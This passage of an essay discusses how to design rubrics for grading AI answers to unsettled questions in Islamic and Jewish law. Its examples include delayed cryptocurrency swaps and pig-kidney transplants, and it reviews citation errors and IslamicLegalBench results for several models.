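| Inconsistency (*naqd*) | Does the answer explain known cases that have the cause without the ruling? |
| Relevant difference (*farq*) | Does the answer explain why the main difference between the two cases doesn't matter? |
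| Reversal (*qalb*) | Does the cause support the stated ruling better than its opposite? |
| Conceding the cause (*al-qawl bi-mujab al-'illa*) | Does the analogy establish the ruling in dispute and not some other point? |
| Counter-argument (*mu'arada*) | Does the answer respond to the strongest rival proof? |

These questions are still too general for consistent marking. Two raters may think of different counterexamples, or one may think of none. The rubric's author can avoid much of this by writing the counterexample into the criterion. For the traveller's fast, the criterion "explains why a porter at home does not get the concession" is much easier to mark than "is free of inconsistency".

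Raters also shouldn't assume that every objection defeats an argument. Komath stresses that the manuals include standard replies as well as objections, and that an argument which answers the objections remains legitimate even if the opposing argument does too. In his example, a buyer dies while he still has a time-limited right to return the goods. Shafi'is argue that his heirs inherit this right, as they inherit a mortgage, because both are rights of the deceased. Hanafis reply that returning the goods depends on the buyer's intention, which nobody can inherit. If raters have to decide whether the cause is really present in the new case, their marks will follow their school. A Hanafi can give a Shafi'i argument full marks if the question is whether the answer argues that the cause is present and responds to the known objection.

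Even then, raters may disagree about what counts as meeting an objection. Siddiqui translates a debate between al-Juwayni and al-Shirazi, both leading Shafi'is, about a man who works out the direction of prayer as best he can, prays, and then becomes certain he faced the wrong way. Al-Juwayni ruled that he must pray again, as he would if he had prayed at the wrong time. Al-Shirazi objected that direction is a less weighty condition than time. Travellers may disregard direction in voluntary prayers but must keep to the set time of any voluntary prayer that has one. Soldiers in battle may disregard direction in obligatory prayers but must still keep to the time. Al-Juwayni answered that two cases need not match in every respect, as long as they share the cause of the ruling.

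Al-Juwayni's principle is sound, and it would defeat an opponent who listed trivial differences. But al-Shirazi's were not trivial, since they concerned how strictly the law enforces each condition. A rater should give an answer like al-Juwayni's the mark only if it also shows that the shared cause still applies despite these differences.

### May one cryptocurrency be swapped for another with delayed delivery?

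Suppose Amina sends Bilal one bitcoin today, and Bilal promises to send her an agreed amount of ether, a different cryptocurrency, in thirty days. The classical books predate cryptocurrency, but they cover delayed exchange at length, starting from a hadith about six commodities.

Muhammad told Muslims to exchange gold for gold, silver for silver, wheat for wheat, barley for barley, dates for dates and salt for salt only in equal amounts and on the spot. If the kinds differ, the amounts may differ, but both parties must still deliver on the spot. Jurists apply the delivery rule separately to the two metals and the four foods, so a buyer may pay gold now for wheat later. An exchange that breaks these rules is a form of usury (*riba*).

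Exchanging gold for silver with delayed delivery is therefore a settled case, and it is prohibited. The new case is exchanging bitcoin for ether. Muhammad gave no reason for the rule, so jurists had to infer its cause, and they disagreed about what it was.

Al-Marghinani's *Hidaya*, a standard Hanafi manual, defines the operative cause of the usury rule as sale by weight or volume, together with kind. Either half is enough to forbid delay, so the two goods need only be of the same kind or share the same form of measurement. Gold and silver, for example, differ in kind, but merchants weigh both. Bitcoin and ether are not sold by weight or volume, so if they also count as different kinds, the usury rule does not forbid swapping one for the other. The Hanafi literature on copper coins supports this result. Such coins circulated by number, and the eleventh-century jurist al-Sarakhsi allowed a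 buyer to pay silver for copper coins that the seller did not yet have. Ibn Qudama's *al-Mughni* notes that the best-known report from Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the founder of the Hanbali school, also bases the rule for gold and silver on weight and kind.

The answer still has to show that bitcoin and ether are different kinds. If a Hanafi jurist treated all cryptocurrencies as one kind, the delay would be forbidden.

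**Monetary function, confined to gold and silver.** The Shafi'is hold that usury rules cover gold and silver because these metals are by nature what people use as prices. Al-Shirazi argues in *al-Muhadhdhab* that two goods sharing a cause of usury cannot be exchanged with a delay, yet everyone allows a buyer to pay silver now for goods of all kinds later, including goods sold by weight. The cause must therefore be unique to gold and silver. Al-Nawawi, a later Shafi'i, concluded in his *Majmu'* that the usury rules do not apply to copper coins, even if they circulate like gold and silver. Bitcoin is in the same position as the copper coins, so the prohibition again does not apply to the swap.

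**Monetary function in general.** Another report from Ahmad ibn Hanbal gives monetary function as the cause, and the fourteenth-century Hanbalis Ibn Taymiyya and Ibn al-Qayyim preferred it. They held that anything people use as money falls under the rules for gold and silver. In the *Mudawwana*, an early collection of Maliki law, Malik similarly said that if people came to use leather as coined money, he would dislike its exchange for gold or silver with a delay. Later Malikis disagreed over whether the cause extends beyond the two metals, so one cannot simply assign the school a verdict. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy applied the rules for gold and silver to paper money in 1986. If bitcoin and ether are money too, Bilal must deliver his ether at once, and the swap with a thirty-day delay is forbidden.

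Jurists who agree on the operative cause can still reach different verdicts if they disagree about whether it is present in a particular case. Ibn al-Qayyim described money as the standard by which people value other goods, and he thought that its own value should be stable. One jurist could apply this description to bitcoin and conclude that it is not money because its price moves sharply, while another could conclude that it is money because people do pay with it.

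All these analogies have faced the classical objections. The weight theory is open to the charge of inconsistency because silver and iron are both sold by weight, yet a buyer may pay silver now for iron delivered later. Al-Shirazi and, after him, Ibn al-Qayyim both raised this objection, though they adopted different causes. Al-Marghinani, discussing a similar sale of saffron, replied that people weigh coins and ordinary goods in different ways, so the two do not truly share a measure. His reply is somewhat strained, but it does answer the objection.

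Hanafis reject the confined cause, arguing that a cause that never extends to a new case is useless for analogy. Shafi'is answer that it is useful because it shows where the ruling stops. A rubric that required every cause to be transferable would fail an answer that took the Shafi'i position, however well it was argued.

Ibn Taymiyya was not bound by Shafi'i rulings, so an opponent of the general monetary theory cannot show that his position is inconsistent by citing the Shafi'i ruling on copper coins as a case of money without usury rules. Al-Juwayni's manual makes a similar distinction between premises that fail by the proponent's own standards and premises that fail only by the opponent's. Raters need to make this distinction too, or they will mark every school as inconsistent for disagreeing with the others.

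An answer can thus earn full marks whether its derivation permits or forbids the swap, but not if it changes its account of the cause halfway. For example, a model might apply the rules for gold to bitcoin because bitcoin is money, and then permit a delay because it is not weighed. Respected books support each step, but the two steps rest on different causes. A useful criterion is therefore whether the answer says whose account of the cause it follows and keeps to it. Even a perfect score here would concern only the delay, because the analogy does not show whether cryptocurrency is too speculative to own.

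### Building a rule from a paradigm case in Jewish law

The closest Jewish counterpart is *binyan av*, one of the thirteen rules of interpretation that tradition attributes to Rabbi Ishmael. In it, the rabbis build a general rule from one or two paradigm cases. The standard way to refute it (a *pirka*) is to point to a feature that the paradigm has and the new case lacks. In Islamic terms, this is the objection from relevant difference.

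A passage in the Talmud (Bava Kamma 6a) shows how the attack and the defence work. The rabbis consider whether a man is liable if he leaves a stone or a knife on his roof, an ordinary wind blows it down, he gives up ownership of it, and it later injures someone where it lies. The Torah makes a person liable for an open pit, and an object lying in the road is much like a pit. The refutation is that the wind moved the knife, whereas no outside force helps to make a pit dangerous. The rabbis then turn to fire, for which a person is liable even though the wind carries it. The refutation this time is that fire travels and does damage as it goes, while the knife lay still. The reply is that a pit also lies still, and its owner is liable.

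Each paradigm answers the objection to the other, so liability rests on the feature they share, which is that the person was responsible for guarding against the danger. The new case shares that feature, so the man is liable. A rater can check this reasoning with much the same questions as in the table. Did the answer identify the difference between the knife and the pit? Did it find another case showing that the difference doesn't matter? An answer that said only "a knife in the road is like a pit" would reach the right result but leave out the passage's reasoning about that difference.

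Written responsa are often much less explicit. Tamás Turán discusses several in *Studies in Responsa Literature*, edited by Bányai and Komoróczy (2011). In one, someone asked a gaon, the head of an early medieval academy in Babylonia, whether a Torah scroll's crown may be put on a person's head. The gaon forbade it, even for a bridegroom, and his whole argument was the principle that "in holy things we go higher but not lower".

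This principle settles the matter only if the crown is holy and a human head is a lower place for it, and both premises are left unstated. A responsum attributed to Hai Gaon permits the practice in an apparently very similar case. It denies that the crown is holy, because people had attached it to the scroll only for the occasion and had not designated it for that use. Turán also doubts the second premise, since it is unclear why wearing the crown would degrade it if the wearer is performing an important commandment. He concludes that the principle served mainly a rhetorical purpose.

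The gaon who forbade the practice would lose marks on the checklist for not verifying that the cause was present. This might be unfair to him, because the original question has not survived and may have described the crown. That excuse doesn't apply to a model answering a user today, because its answer can include an explanation of why an object is holy if the ruling relies on that holiness.

A ruling from the school of Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, comes closer to a full analogy. It forbids a sick person to say the main daily prayer because illness distracts the mind. It cites the father of the Talmudic sage Samuel, who did not pray for three days after a journey, and a rule that a person under the influence of drink must not pray. Distraction is a plausible cause in both cases. But Samuel's father could have refrained from praying without being forbidden to pray, an objection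 listed in the table as "conceding the cause." The rule about drink better supports a prohibition, although an opponent could reply that a drunk person also lacks dignity. Rabbi Meir of Rothenburg ruled more mildly that a sick person is exempt.

Some authorities preferred not to give their reasons. Turán recounts that Rabbi Hayyim Soloveitchik (1853–1918) once sent a difficult case to Rabbi Isaac Elhanan Spektor and insisted on receiving only the ruling. Giving reasons invites criticism, which can lead to a challenge to the ruling itself. A great decisor's ruling may carry authority for his followers without reasons, but a rubric that scores derivations can't be applied to it. Researchers who want model answers from the responsa will have to choose authors who explain their reasoning more fully, or ask living rabbis to supply the missing steps.

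### Schools that reject analogy

Some Muslim jurists reject analogy as a way of finding God's law. The Zahiri school, whose best-known author is Ibn Hazm (d. 1064), takes rulings only from what the texts explicitly cover. According to Komath, Ibn Hazm objected that analogies are not always deductively valid and accepted them only when they could take the form of a valid syllogism. Chellan describes an older argument for restraint, based on a hadith in which God stays silent about some things out of compassion and people should not look for rules about them. On this view, a new case that no text covers needs no religious ruling.

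Al-Ghazali replied that nobody can apply the law without probable reasoning. The giver of alms, for example, never knows for certain that the recipient is poor. This example is weaker than it looks, because judging that a man is poor means verifying a condition the text itself lays down. Ibn Hazm could accept that and still refuse to extend a text to something it does not mention.

Most Twelver Shi'i jurists also reject analogy when a jurist has inferred the cause. They generally accept extending a ruling if the text states the cause, or if the new case is an even stronger instance of what the text forbids. A rubric for a Twelver answer could therefore keep the criterion about explicit textual causes but would have to drop those that reward inferring a cause by suitability, elimination or co-variation.

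Even Sunni jurists of the same school disagree about how weak an analogy can be and still be acceptable. Al-Shirazi rejected analogies based on resemblance alone, without evidence of a cause, while al-Juwayni accepted some of them. Graders using a rubric written by either man would have marked down some arguments that the other would use.

The cryptocurrency question shows how much this matters for scoring. Ibn Hazm limited this kind of usury to the six commodities in the hadith, so he would only need to point out that bitcoin is not among them. A Twelver jurist could cite a report from Ja'far al-Sadiq, the sixth imam, that usury occurs only in what people measure or weigh. This criterion is close to the Hanafi cause, but the jurist takes it from a text and draws no analogy. Both answers would fail most of the questions in the table, even though they could be faultless by their schools' standards.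 For such answers, a rater should mark those questions as not applicable and instead check whether the answer found the relevant texts and applied them correctly.

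## Scoring the weighing of harm and benefit

Sometimes nobody doubts that an old ruling covers a new case, but obeying it would cause someone serious hardship. Surgeons can now offer a patient with kidney failure a kidney from a gene-edited pig, an animal that both Islam and Judaism forbid people to eat. Muslim jurists handle such conflicts by weighing harms against benefits under rules they have developed over centuries, and Jewish law has its own rules for need and loss. A rubric can score how well an answer applies these rules, but the weighing is so closely tied to the verdict that a rater's own priorities can easily affect the marks.

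### Which benefits count in Islamic law

In his treatise *al-Mustasfa*, Al-Ghazali defines benefit (*maslaha*) not as whatever people find useful but as the protection of five things that the law exists to preserve: religion, life, intellect, offspring and property. Jurists rank the interests that serve these purposes as necessities, needs or improvements. Necessities are those without which one of the five would be lost, such as the ban on murder, which protects life. Needs spare people hardship, as when a traveller may postpone the fast. Improvements make life cleaner and more dignified.

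Al-Ghazali also sorted benefits by whether a text supports them, conflicts with them, or doesn't address them. His example of a conflict is a king who had sex during the Ramadan fast. A scholar told him to fast for two months, because freeing a slave would cost a king too little to deter him. The point about deterrence is sensible, but al-Ghazali rejected the ruling because the hadith of the Bedouin allows freeing a slave as penance. An answer that reasons like this scholar should lose marks even if it is right about how kings behave.

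On questions the texts don't address, al-Ghazali accepted a benefit only if it was a necessity, was certain or nearly so, and concerned the whole Muslim community. In his example, an enemy army advances behind Muslim captives. The defenders may shoot, because otherwise the enemy will overrun the country and kill everyone, including the captives. They may not shoot if the enemy is sheltering behind captives in a fortress that the Muslims can do without. People in a sinking boat may not throw one passenger overboard to save the rest, because the people aboard are only a small group. Maliki jurists more readily accepted benefits that the texts don't address.

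The Shafi'i jurist Ibn 'Abd al-Salam (d. 1262) set out a general procedure for weighing harm and benefit in *Qawa'id al-ahkam*. A person should secure the benefit and avoid the harm if both are possible. Otherwise, he should avoid the harm if it is greater and accept it if the benefit is greater. Ibn 'Abd al-Salam cited Quran 2:219, which says that wine and gambling have benefits but that their sin is greater. By the same procedure, a man may have a gangrenous hand cut off to save his life. Ibn 'Abd al-Salam thought people learn about worldly harms and benefits from experience, custom and reasonable estimates, so medical evidence belongs in the weighing.

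Al-Shatibi (d. 1388), a Maliki, argued in *al-Muwafaqat* that almost everything in this world mixes benefit and harm, and that the law follows whichever predominates. He inferred the law's purposes from many rulings taken together. He also held that an improvement must give way if keeping it would destroy a necessity, and he listed avoiding impure food among the improvements. This helps the case for transplanting a pig's kidney. A defender of the ban on pork could reply that this ranking describes the ban's purpose, and that the ban is still an explicit command of the Quran.

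### Necessity and its limits

Quran 2:173 forbids carrion, blood and pork, but people who eat them out of necessity do not sin, provided that they neither desire the food nor take more than they need. In the Sunday Tribune's *Are all cultures ready to accept pig organ transplants* (2024), a mufti in Durban applies this exception to a person who can survive only by eating pork. The *Majalla*, the Ottoman civil code of 1869–76, lists related maxims: necessity makes forbidden things permissible, but only as far as the necessity extends; people should choose the lesser of two harms; and averting harm takes priority over gaining a benefit.

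Al-Ghazali's requirement that a benefit concern the whole community does not apply to this exception, because the exception rests on a text. An answer that rules out transplanting a pig's kidney because the operation would save only one person uses the wrong test.

The maxim that averting harm takes priority over securing benefit can favour either side, depending on how an answer describes the case. For example, a patient who no longer needs dialysis can be said to have gained a benefit or escaped a harm. The maxim also cannot be absolute, because Ibn 'Abd al-Salam's procedure lets a large benefit justify a small harm. An answer that only quotes the maxim has therefore not yet weighed the harm against the benefit.

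### Need, loss and protective bans in Jewish law

The Talmud (Berakhot 9a) tells of two scholars who got drunk at a wedding and did not say the evening Shema, a daily declaration of faith, before dawn. Rabbi Joshua ben Levi let them say it late because they could rely on Rabbi Shimon's lenient opinion in a time of need. Broyde's looser view of Jewish law rests on this principle. A grader can check that an answer using the principle names the lenient opinion, describes the need and does not present the leniency as the ordinary rule.

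Great loss, by contrast, lifts a stringency but does not override a prohibition. Rabbi Moses Isserles (d. 1572), whose glosses guide Ashkenazi practice, often permitted food of doubtful status if throwing it away would cause great loss. He explained that he thought the law allowed such food anyway and that later authorities had merely been strict. An answer would misapply this rule if it permitted plainly non-kosher meat because the butcher would otherwise go bankrupt.

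Jewish authorities can also forbid something that the law permits if they think the times require it. Broyde considers this power (*migdar milta*) even more subjective than weighing sources. Maimonides required courts to be open about using it. Judges may ban poultry cooked in milk as a safeguard, but if they claim that the Torah itself forbids it, they break the rule against adding to the Torah. A rater can easily check whether an answer labels a ban as protective and names the danger, but will find it harder to mark whether the danger justifies the ban.

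Saving a life overrides nearly every commandment, so the fact that the kidney comes from a pig hardly matters in Jewish law. In Rabin's *Pig organ transplants may pose a dilemma for some Jews and Muslims*, an Orthodox Union leader adds that the ban on pigs today covers only eating them. The remaining concern is medical risk. John Loike and Jonah Rubin wrote the Jewish part of Hurst, Ali and colleagues (2025), *Religious Perspectives Regarding the Ethical Issues Associated With Clinical Xenotransplantation*. They think a patient may be obliged to accept a treatment that will certainly prolong life by more than a year without undue suffering. When the outcome is less certain, they leave many decisions to the informed patient.

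### May a Muslim patient accept a pig's kidney?

A hypothetical Muslim patient in his sixties depends on dialysis, in which a machine cleans his blood. His medical situation resembles that of Tim Andrews, an American who received a pig kidney in January 2025 at age 66. Mint's *Pig kidney keeps 66-year-old man off dialysis for 9 months* reports that Andrews had a 9% chance of receiving a human kidney within five years and a more than 40% risk of dying or being removed from the waiting list.

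Mass General Brigham, which treated Andrews, describes the outcome in *How a pig-kidney xenotransplant served as a successful bridge to human transplant*. The kidney worked at once and kept him off dialysis for 271 days. Doctors treated an early episode of rejection and detected no pig pathogens. After about six months he had an infection, and they reduced the drugs that suppressed his immune system. Damage to the kidney's small blood vessels then progressed until the organ failed. He returned to dialysis and received a human kidney in January 2026.

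Results for other patients vary. The first living recipient died in 2024, 52 days after the transplant, from heart problems that the hospital considers unrelated to it. eGenesis, which engineered the pigs, said in September 2026 that three of its five recipients had gone more than eight months without dialysis. In November, HealthDay's *'I'm Amazed Every Day'* (2026) reported that Molly Falco, 58, had lived with a pig kidney for a year, longer than any other known patient. She tires easily, wears a mask in public and has a slight tremor from her medication, but she can cook and drive again. These cases have no comparison group, and eGenesis helped fund the Andrews study. The company's 33-patient trial is due to start in January 2027.

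The patient can therefore hope for months off dialysis, perhaps a year or more, and possibly a human kidney later. He has to weigh this against the surgery, the risk of rejection and the higher risk of infection from immune-suppressing drugs. An animal virus could also spread to other people. United Therapeutics, which runs its own trials, plans to monitor recipients for such infections for the rest of their lives. Mansur Ali, who wrote the Sunni part of the article by Hurst and colleagues, mentions restrictions on recipients' sex lives and concerns about their identity. Shabih Haider Zaidi, who wrote the Shia part, responds to the worry about impurity by stating that a transplanted organ becomes pure over time, so the recipient can perform all his religious duties.

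Jurists have ruled on pig organs in general. MEMRI (2021), a media monitoring group, translated a fatwa from Al-Azhar in Cairo that forbids transplanting pig kidneys except in urgent need or necessity. Even then, the fatwa requires that there be no pure alternative, and it sets a condition about the harm the transplant causes. Ali reports that most contemporary Sunni jurists "begrudgingly permit" pig organs when medically necessary, while some reject them entirely. These rulings do not settle whether this patient meets the conditions on the present evidence.

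Wong and Faris (2023), in *Necessity in Xenotransplantation*, set out the conditions in detail and concluded that pig organs did not yet satisfy them. At the time, no living person had received a pig kidney, and they noted that nobody had successfully transplanted a whole animal organ to treat organ failure. An answer that repeated their claim today would be out of date, though it could still reach their conclusion on other grounds.

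Dialysis is the hardest point. Wong and Faris require in one list that no better lawful alternative exist, and in another that the transplant be the only method available to the patient. Dialysis keeps the patient alive, so the second, stricter requirement rules out the transplant. The first may still allow it, because transplant patients generally live longer and better than dialysis patients, although nobody has yet shown this for pig kidneys.

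A human kidney is the obvious alternative, but the supply is short. HealthDay reports that about 90,000 Americans are on the waiting list and that fewer than 26,000 transplants were done last year. United Therapeutics designed its latest trial for people who cannot have a human kidney or are unlikely to get one in time. Scholars also disagree about whether a human kidney transplant is lawful. According to Wong and Faris, scholars in the Indian subcontinent disallow human organ transplants, so a human kidney is not a lawful alternative for a patient who follows them.

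Wong and Faris also require the threat to the patient to be more than 75% certain, judged from the patient's point of view. Andrews's risk of death or removal from the list was known only to exceed 40%, which does not show that he met this threshold. But his kidneys had already failed, and he had a 91% chance of not getting a human kidney within five years. He therefore meets the condition if years of dialysis count as severe harm, but may not if the relevant harm is death. Because the result depends on this choice, an answer that cites the threshold without saying which harm it applies to is incomplete.

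Permission based on necessity is also temporary, and Wong and Faris require patients to stop a forbidden treatment once a lawful one becomes available. A starving man can stop eating pork once he finds other food, but a patient with a working pig kidney would need another operation to replace it with a human one. An answer that permits the transplant should say whether the patient must accept that operation if a human kidney becomes available.

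A strong answer could permit the transplant because life ranks above purity, the patient is unlikely to get a human kidney, and dialysis does not remove the danger. An equally strong answer could forbid it because dialysis is lawful and keeps him alive, and only one person is known to have kept a pig kidney for a year.

### Does the verdict return through the weighing?

A sceptic would say that raters cannot give both answers the same mark. Wong and Faris describe three camps on organ transplants: jurists who forbid them, those who allow them with conditions and those who always allow them. All three cite almost the same verses and hadiths, so much of their disagreement must come from how they interpret those texts and rank the interests involved. The jurists who forbid human transplants, for instance, put spiritual concerns above prolonging life. A rater from that camp could call the permissive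 answer's weighing unsound simply because it puts life first.

How often raters do this is an empirical question, but some criteria give them far more opportunity than others.

| Criterion | Question for the rater | Does the mark depend on the rater's own ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does the answer cover survival, life on dialysis, medical risks, infection of others, purity and the animal's treatment? | No, if the rubric fixes the list |
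| Evidence | Does it source and date its medical claims, and admit how few patients there are? | No |
| Alternatives | Does it discuss dialysis and a human kidney, and say whether each is lawful on the view it follows? | No |
| Ranking rule | Does it rank each interest by a stated rule and name whose rule it is? | No, if any recognised rule earns the mark |
| Consistency | Does it apply that rule to both sides? | Seldom |
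| Limits | Does it say what change in the facts would end the permission or lift the ban? | No |
| Opposing interest | Does it respond to the strongest interest on the other side? | Partly |
| Proportion | Does it give each interest the weight it deserves? | Yes |

Scoring answers for completeness avoids the objection only if the list of interests comes from jurists of several camps. A rater who thinks worries about a recipient's identity are superstitious might not notice when an answer omits them, while another rater would consider them essential. If the rubric includes every interest that a recognised jurist has raised, both raters can check whether the answer mentions each one, even if they disagree about how much it matters. The answer may still give an interest no weight and explain why.

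Raters need similar restraint when they apply the ranking rule. They can check whether an answer follows al-Shatibi in placing life above the avoidance of impure food. They can also catch an answer that requires near-certainty about the danger of infection but relies on a hopeful guess about how long the kidney will last. But if they also judge whether al-Shatibi's ranking is right, their marks will depend on their own school of law.

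Raters may rank the opposing interests differently, so the rubric's author should name the strongest one for each verdict in advance, as with counterexamples to an analogy. An answer that permits the transplant must address the fact that dialysis is lawful and keeps the patient alive. An answer that forbids it must address his risk of dying before a human kidney arrives. Raters should mark separately whether the answer addresses the interest convincingly, because they are more likely to disagree about that.

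If an answer applies a strict order of priority, such as life before purity, a rater can check whether the conclusion follows. But Ibn 'Abd al-Salam's comparison of greater and lesser harms gives no common scale for comparing a year off dialysis with a small risk of spreading a virus. To score proportion, raters therefore have to provide the weights themselves, and those weights may well determine the verdict.

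However, a rubric that ignored proportion could give a high score to an answer that lists every interest, sources every fact and states a rule, but then decides that a slight tremor outweighs a likely death. It would also miss a known weakness, since models score low on integrating considerations in MoReBench. One compromise is to deduct marks only when raters from opposing camps all reject the weighing. The tremor answer would then lose marks, while the two strong answers about the kidney should keep theirs, provided that each camp has at least one rater who can recognise a defensible argument for the other side.

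## Scoring the use of sources and precedent

Citations are the part of an answer's reasoning that raters can most often check by looking something up, so scores for them depend least on the rater's own school. For example, raters who disagree about whether a longer life outweighs the ban on pork can still agree on whether a hadith exists. But an unsettled question has no direct precedent, so the sources an answer cites will usually be about other questions. The rubric's author therefore has to decide which kinds of source count and what raters should check about each.

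### What counts as precedent for a new question

A jurist starts with the doctrine of the school, which is rarely a single opinion. Abu Hanifa and his student Abu Yusuf disagreed on many points, and later Hanafis had to decide which view to follow. Omran and colleagues list six ranks of jurist, following the Syrian scholar Wahba al-Zuhayli (d. 2015). The "jurist of preference" chooses between conflicting views within the school. The higher-ranking "restricted jurist" extends the school's logic to matters it has never addressed, while the lower-ranking "jurist of fatwa" applies existing rulings without drawing new analogies.

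An answer to an unsettled question attempts the work of a restricted jurist, who extends a school's rulings to new cases, so it should show which part is the school's own ruling and which part is the extension. An answer that says "The Hanafi school permits swapping bitcoin for ether with a delay" misdescribes the school, whose classical manuals mention neither. The wording "Al-Sarakhsi's ruling on copper coins can be extended to bitcoin" correctly separates the existing ruling from the new application. A rater can check for this separation without knowing whether the swap is lawful.

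Earlier answers to new cases also serve as precedent. Al-Wansharisi (d. 1508) collected many of them in *al-Mi'yar al-mu'rib*, a standard Maliki reference. Today a jurist would also look at the resolutions of fiqh academies, such as the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's 1986 decision on paper money, an obvious starting point for questions about cryptocurrency. An academy's resolution is widely respected but isn't the doctrine of any one school, so an answer shouldn't present it as the Hanafi or Shafi'i position.

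Jewish decisors look for earlier responsa on comparable cases. These can conflict, as the two rulings on wearing a Torah crown do. An answer that cites only the one that supports its verdict misrepresents the precedent. Minority opinions used in a time of need also count as precedent. *Ansari* (2026), a paper about an Islamic chatbot of the same name, treats presenting a minority opinion as the mainstream view as a substantive error, even if the answer sounds right.

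### Four checks on a citation

Suppose a model answers the question about Amina's bitcoin for a Hanafi user. It permits the delayed swap and cites al-Sarakhsi on copper coins.

**Does the source exist?** The rater looks for the passage in al-Sarakhsi's book. This check is easiest for the Quran, which is short and has a fixed text, but models still fail it. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (Ziani, 2026) cites a test on inheritance law in which some models, mostly open-source, made up Quranic verses to justify their answers.

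Hadiths are harder to check. Haque and Islam (2026), in *Hadith computational science in the age of large language models*, explain that older software for analysing hadiths often relied on tidy, well-edited collections such as those of al-Bukhari and Muslim. A newer dataset covers 926 books, whose structure varies much more. Many legal works exist only as scans that computers can't easily search. A rater's failure to find a passage therefore doesn't prove that the model invented it.

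**Does the source say what the answer claims?** An answer can cite a real source but misstate it, for example by claiming that al-Sarakhsi allowed any delayed exchange of money when the passage is only about paying silver for copper coins. In a similar example from Ziani, the Qatari model Fanar attributed a prayer in Quran 7:89 to the prophet Hud, but it belongs to the story of Shu'ayb. Ziani's automatic checker accepted the answer, probably because the prayer sounds like something any prophet might say.

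Errors of this kind may be more common than invention. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (Akbar, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of literature reviews written by GPT-4o, in which about 20% of the citations did not exist and 45% of the real ones contained substantive errors. Giving a model a library to search does not remove the problem. *FARSIQA* (2025) describes an Islamic question-answering system that retrieves texts before it answers. About 55% of the system's failures arose when it wrote the answer, and the developers concluded that its main weakness was reasoning over the texts and combining them faithfully rather than finding them.

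**Does the source carry weight in this school?** Al-Sarakhsi was a leading Hanafi, so his ruling carries weight for this user, but a Shafi'i manual would not, even if the model quoted it perfectly. Abdelaal and colleagues found that models sometimes give another school's ruling even when the question specifies the school.

The kind of source matters too. Omran and colleagues note that Hanafis sometimes prefer analogy over an uncorroborated hadith that only a few people transmitted, while Hanbalis use analogy only when they have no text to guide them. The same hadith could therefore settle a question for a Hanbali but not for a Hanafi. Ahmad adds that chatbots should distinguish sound, good and weak hadiths, which models easily confuse. Once an answer names its school, most of these points are matters of fact. But scholars sometimes grade the same hadith differently, so a rater should accept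 any recognised grading that the answer attributes to someone.

Checking whether a source is the closest one available requires the most judgement, because deciding which old case is closest is already part of the analogy. A Hanafi might think copper coins are closest to bitcoin because people count both rather than weigh them. Another jurist might prefer the 1986 resolution because paper money, like bitcoin, has no use as a metal.

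Ziani reports a simpler dispute, over which Quranic verse makes fasting obligatory. The reference answer was 2:183, which states that God has prescribed fasting. Fanar gave 2:185, which tells those present in the month of Ramadan to fast. The test counted this as an error, although the verse is a reasonable answer. To avoid marking reasonable answers wrong, the rubric's author can list several acceptable sources in advance and let raters add to the list. Raters can then at least check whether the answer cites any of them.

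*Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, takes a related approach. It proposes six categories of failure, each linking a concept from classical jurisprudence to a known type of machine-learning error, and derives evaluation criteria for each. It emphasises chains of transmission, codified schools, grades of certainty and institutional authority. Chains of transmission bear on whether a hadith is genuine, while the other three mainly affect how much weight a source carries.

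### What IslamicLegalBench measured

IslamicLegalBench tests how well models know the books that such citations depend on. To build it, Elmahjub and colleagues had an Islamic law scholar read 38 works spanning about 1,200 years and seven schools: the four main Sunni schools, the Zahiris, and the Twelver and Zaydi Shi'is. The scholar extracted 271 questions and answers, which the team turned into 718 test items in 13 tasks.

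More than a third of the items involve determining whether a named book discusses a certain concept. Other simple tasks involve identifying a book's author, school or century, or determining whether its author mentions another jurist's opinion. The middle tier includes listing the conditions of a contract and comparing two rules. The tasks the scholar considered hardest are explaining the operative cause of a ruling (63 items), applying an analogy to new facts (12), comparing schools (5) and identifying a legal maxim (17).

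Nine models, all but one released in 2025, answered from memory, with no texts to search. OpenAI's o3 compared each answer with a reference answer and gave 2 for an answer with every core element, 1 for an incomplete answer and 0 for an incorrect one. It recorded refusals separately as −1. Two Islamic law experts also marked 140 answers from the seven harder tasks. Their agreement on the scores was 0.73, measured by Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance.

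The table shows results, in percentages, for prompts that included worked examples. The last column is how often a model accepted a false assumption in the question. Lower is better for that column and for hallucination.

| Model | Fully correct | Hallucination | Attribution to jurists | Contract conditions | Operative cause | Analogy | False premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68 | 21 | 47 | 47 | 78 | 50 | 18 |
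| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66 | 19 | 35 | 38 | 75 | 58 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 | 28 | 37 | 35 | 71 | 50 | 8 |
| Grok-4 | 62 | 28 | 35 | 32 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54 | 34 | 27 | 21 | 76 | 58 | 61 |
| Qwen3 235B | 49 | 38 | 31 | 21 | 67 | 50 | 47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47 | 32 | 23 | 24 | 54 | 58 | 41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33 | 59 | 23 | 12 | 48 | 25 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 | 57 | 19 | 9 | 35 | 50 | 73 |

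GPT-5 did best, with an average of 67.65% fully correct answers across the 13 tasks. Each task counts equally, so the five questions comparing schools count as much as the 267 about whether a book discusses a concept. If every question counted equally, GPT-5 would score about 77%. The 267 questions may also be a poor test. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model overall, got 98% of them right and GPT-5 got 94%, which suggests that a model can do well by answering yes most of the time.

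GPT-5's hallucination rate was 21.25%. Under the scoring rules, every incorrect answer counts as a hallucination, as does any partly correct answer that contains invented details, so this is not a rate of invented sources. The published numbers do not fully follow these rules. On the maxim task, GPT-5 was incorrect on 23.53% of the items but had a hallucination rate of only 5.88%.

The attribution task is closer to a citation check. Each question is about whether an author mentions another jurist's opinion on some point and, if so, whose. No model answered even half of the questions correctly. Models also rarely declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 27% of the questions, but GPT-5 declined only 1%.

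Another 51 items contain a false premise. One is a question about what is distinctively Maliki in *Bada'i' al-sana'i'*, which it calls a major Maliki work although the book is Hanafi. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86.27% of these premises, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted under 8%. (The paper's abstract puts six models above 40%, but its detailed results show five.) This matters for the check on weight, because a user who assigns a book to the wrong school may get an answer that treats it as an authority in that school.

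### Does fluent reasoning hide missing knowledge?

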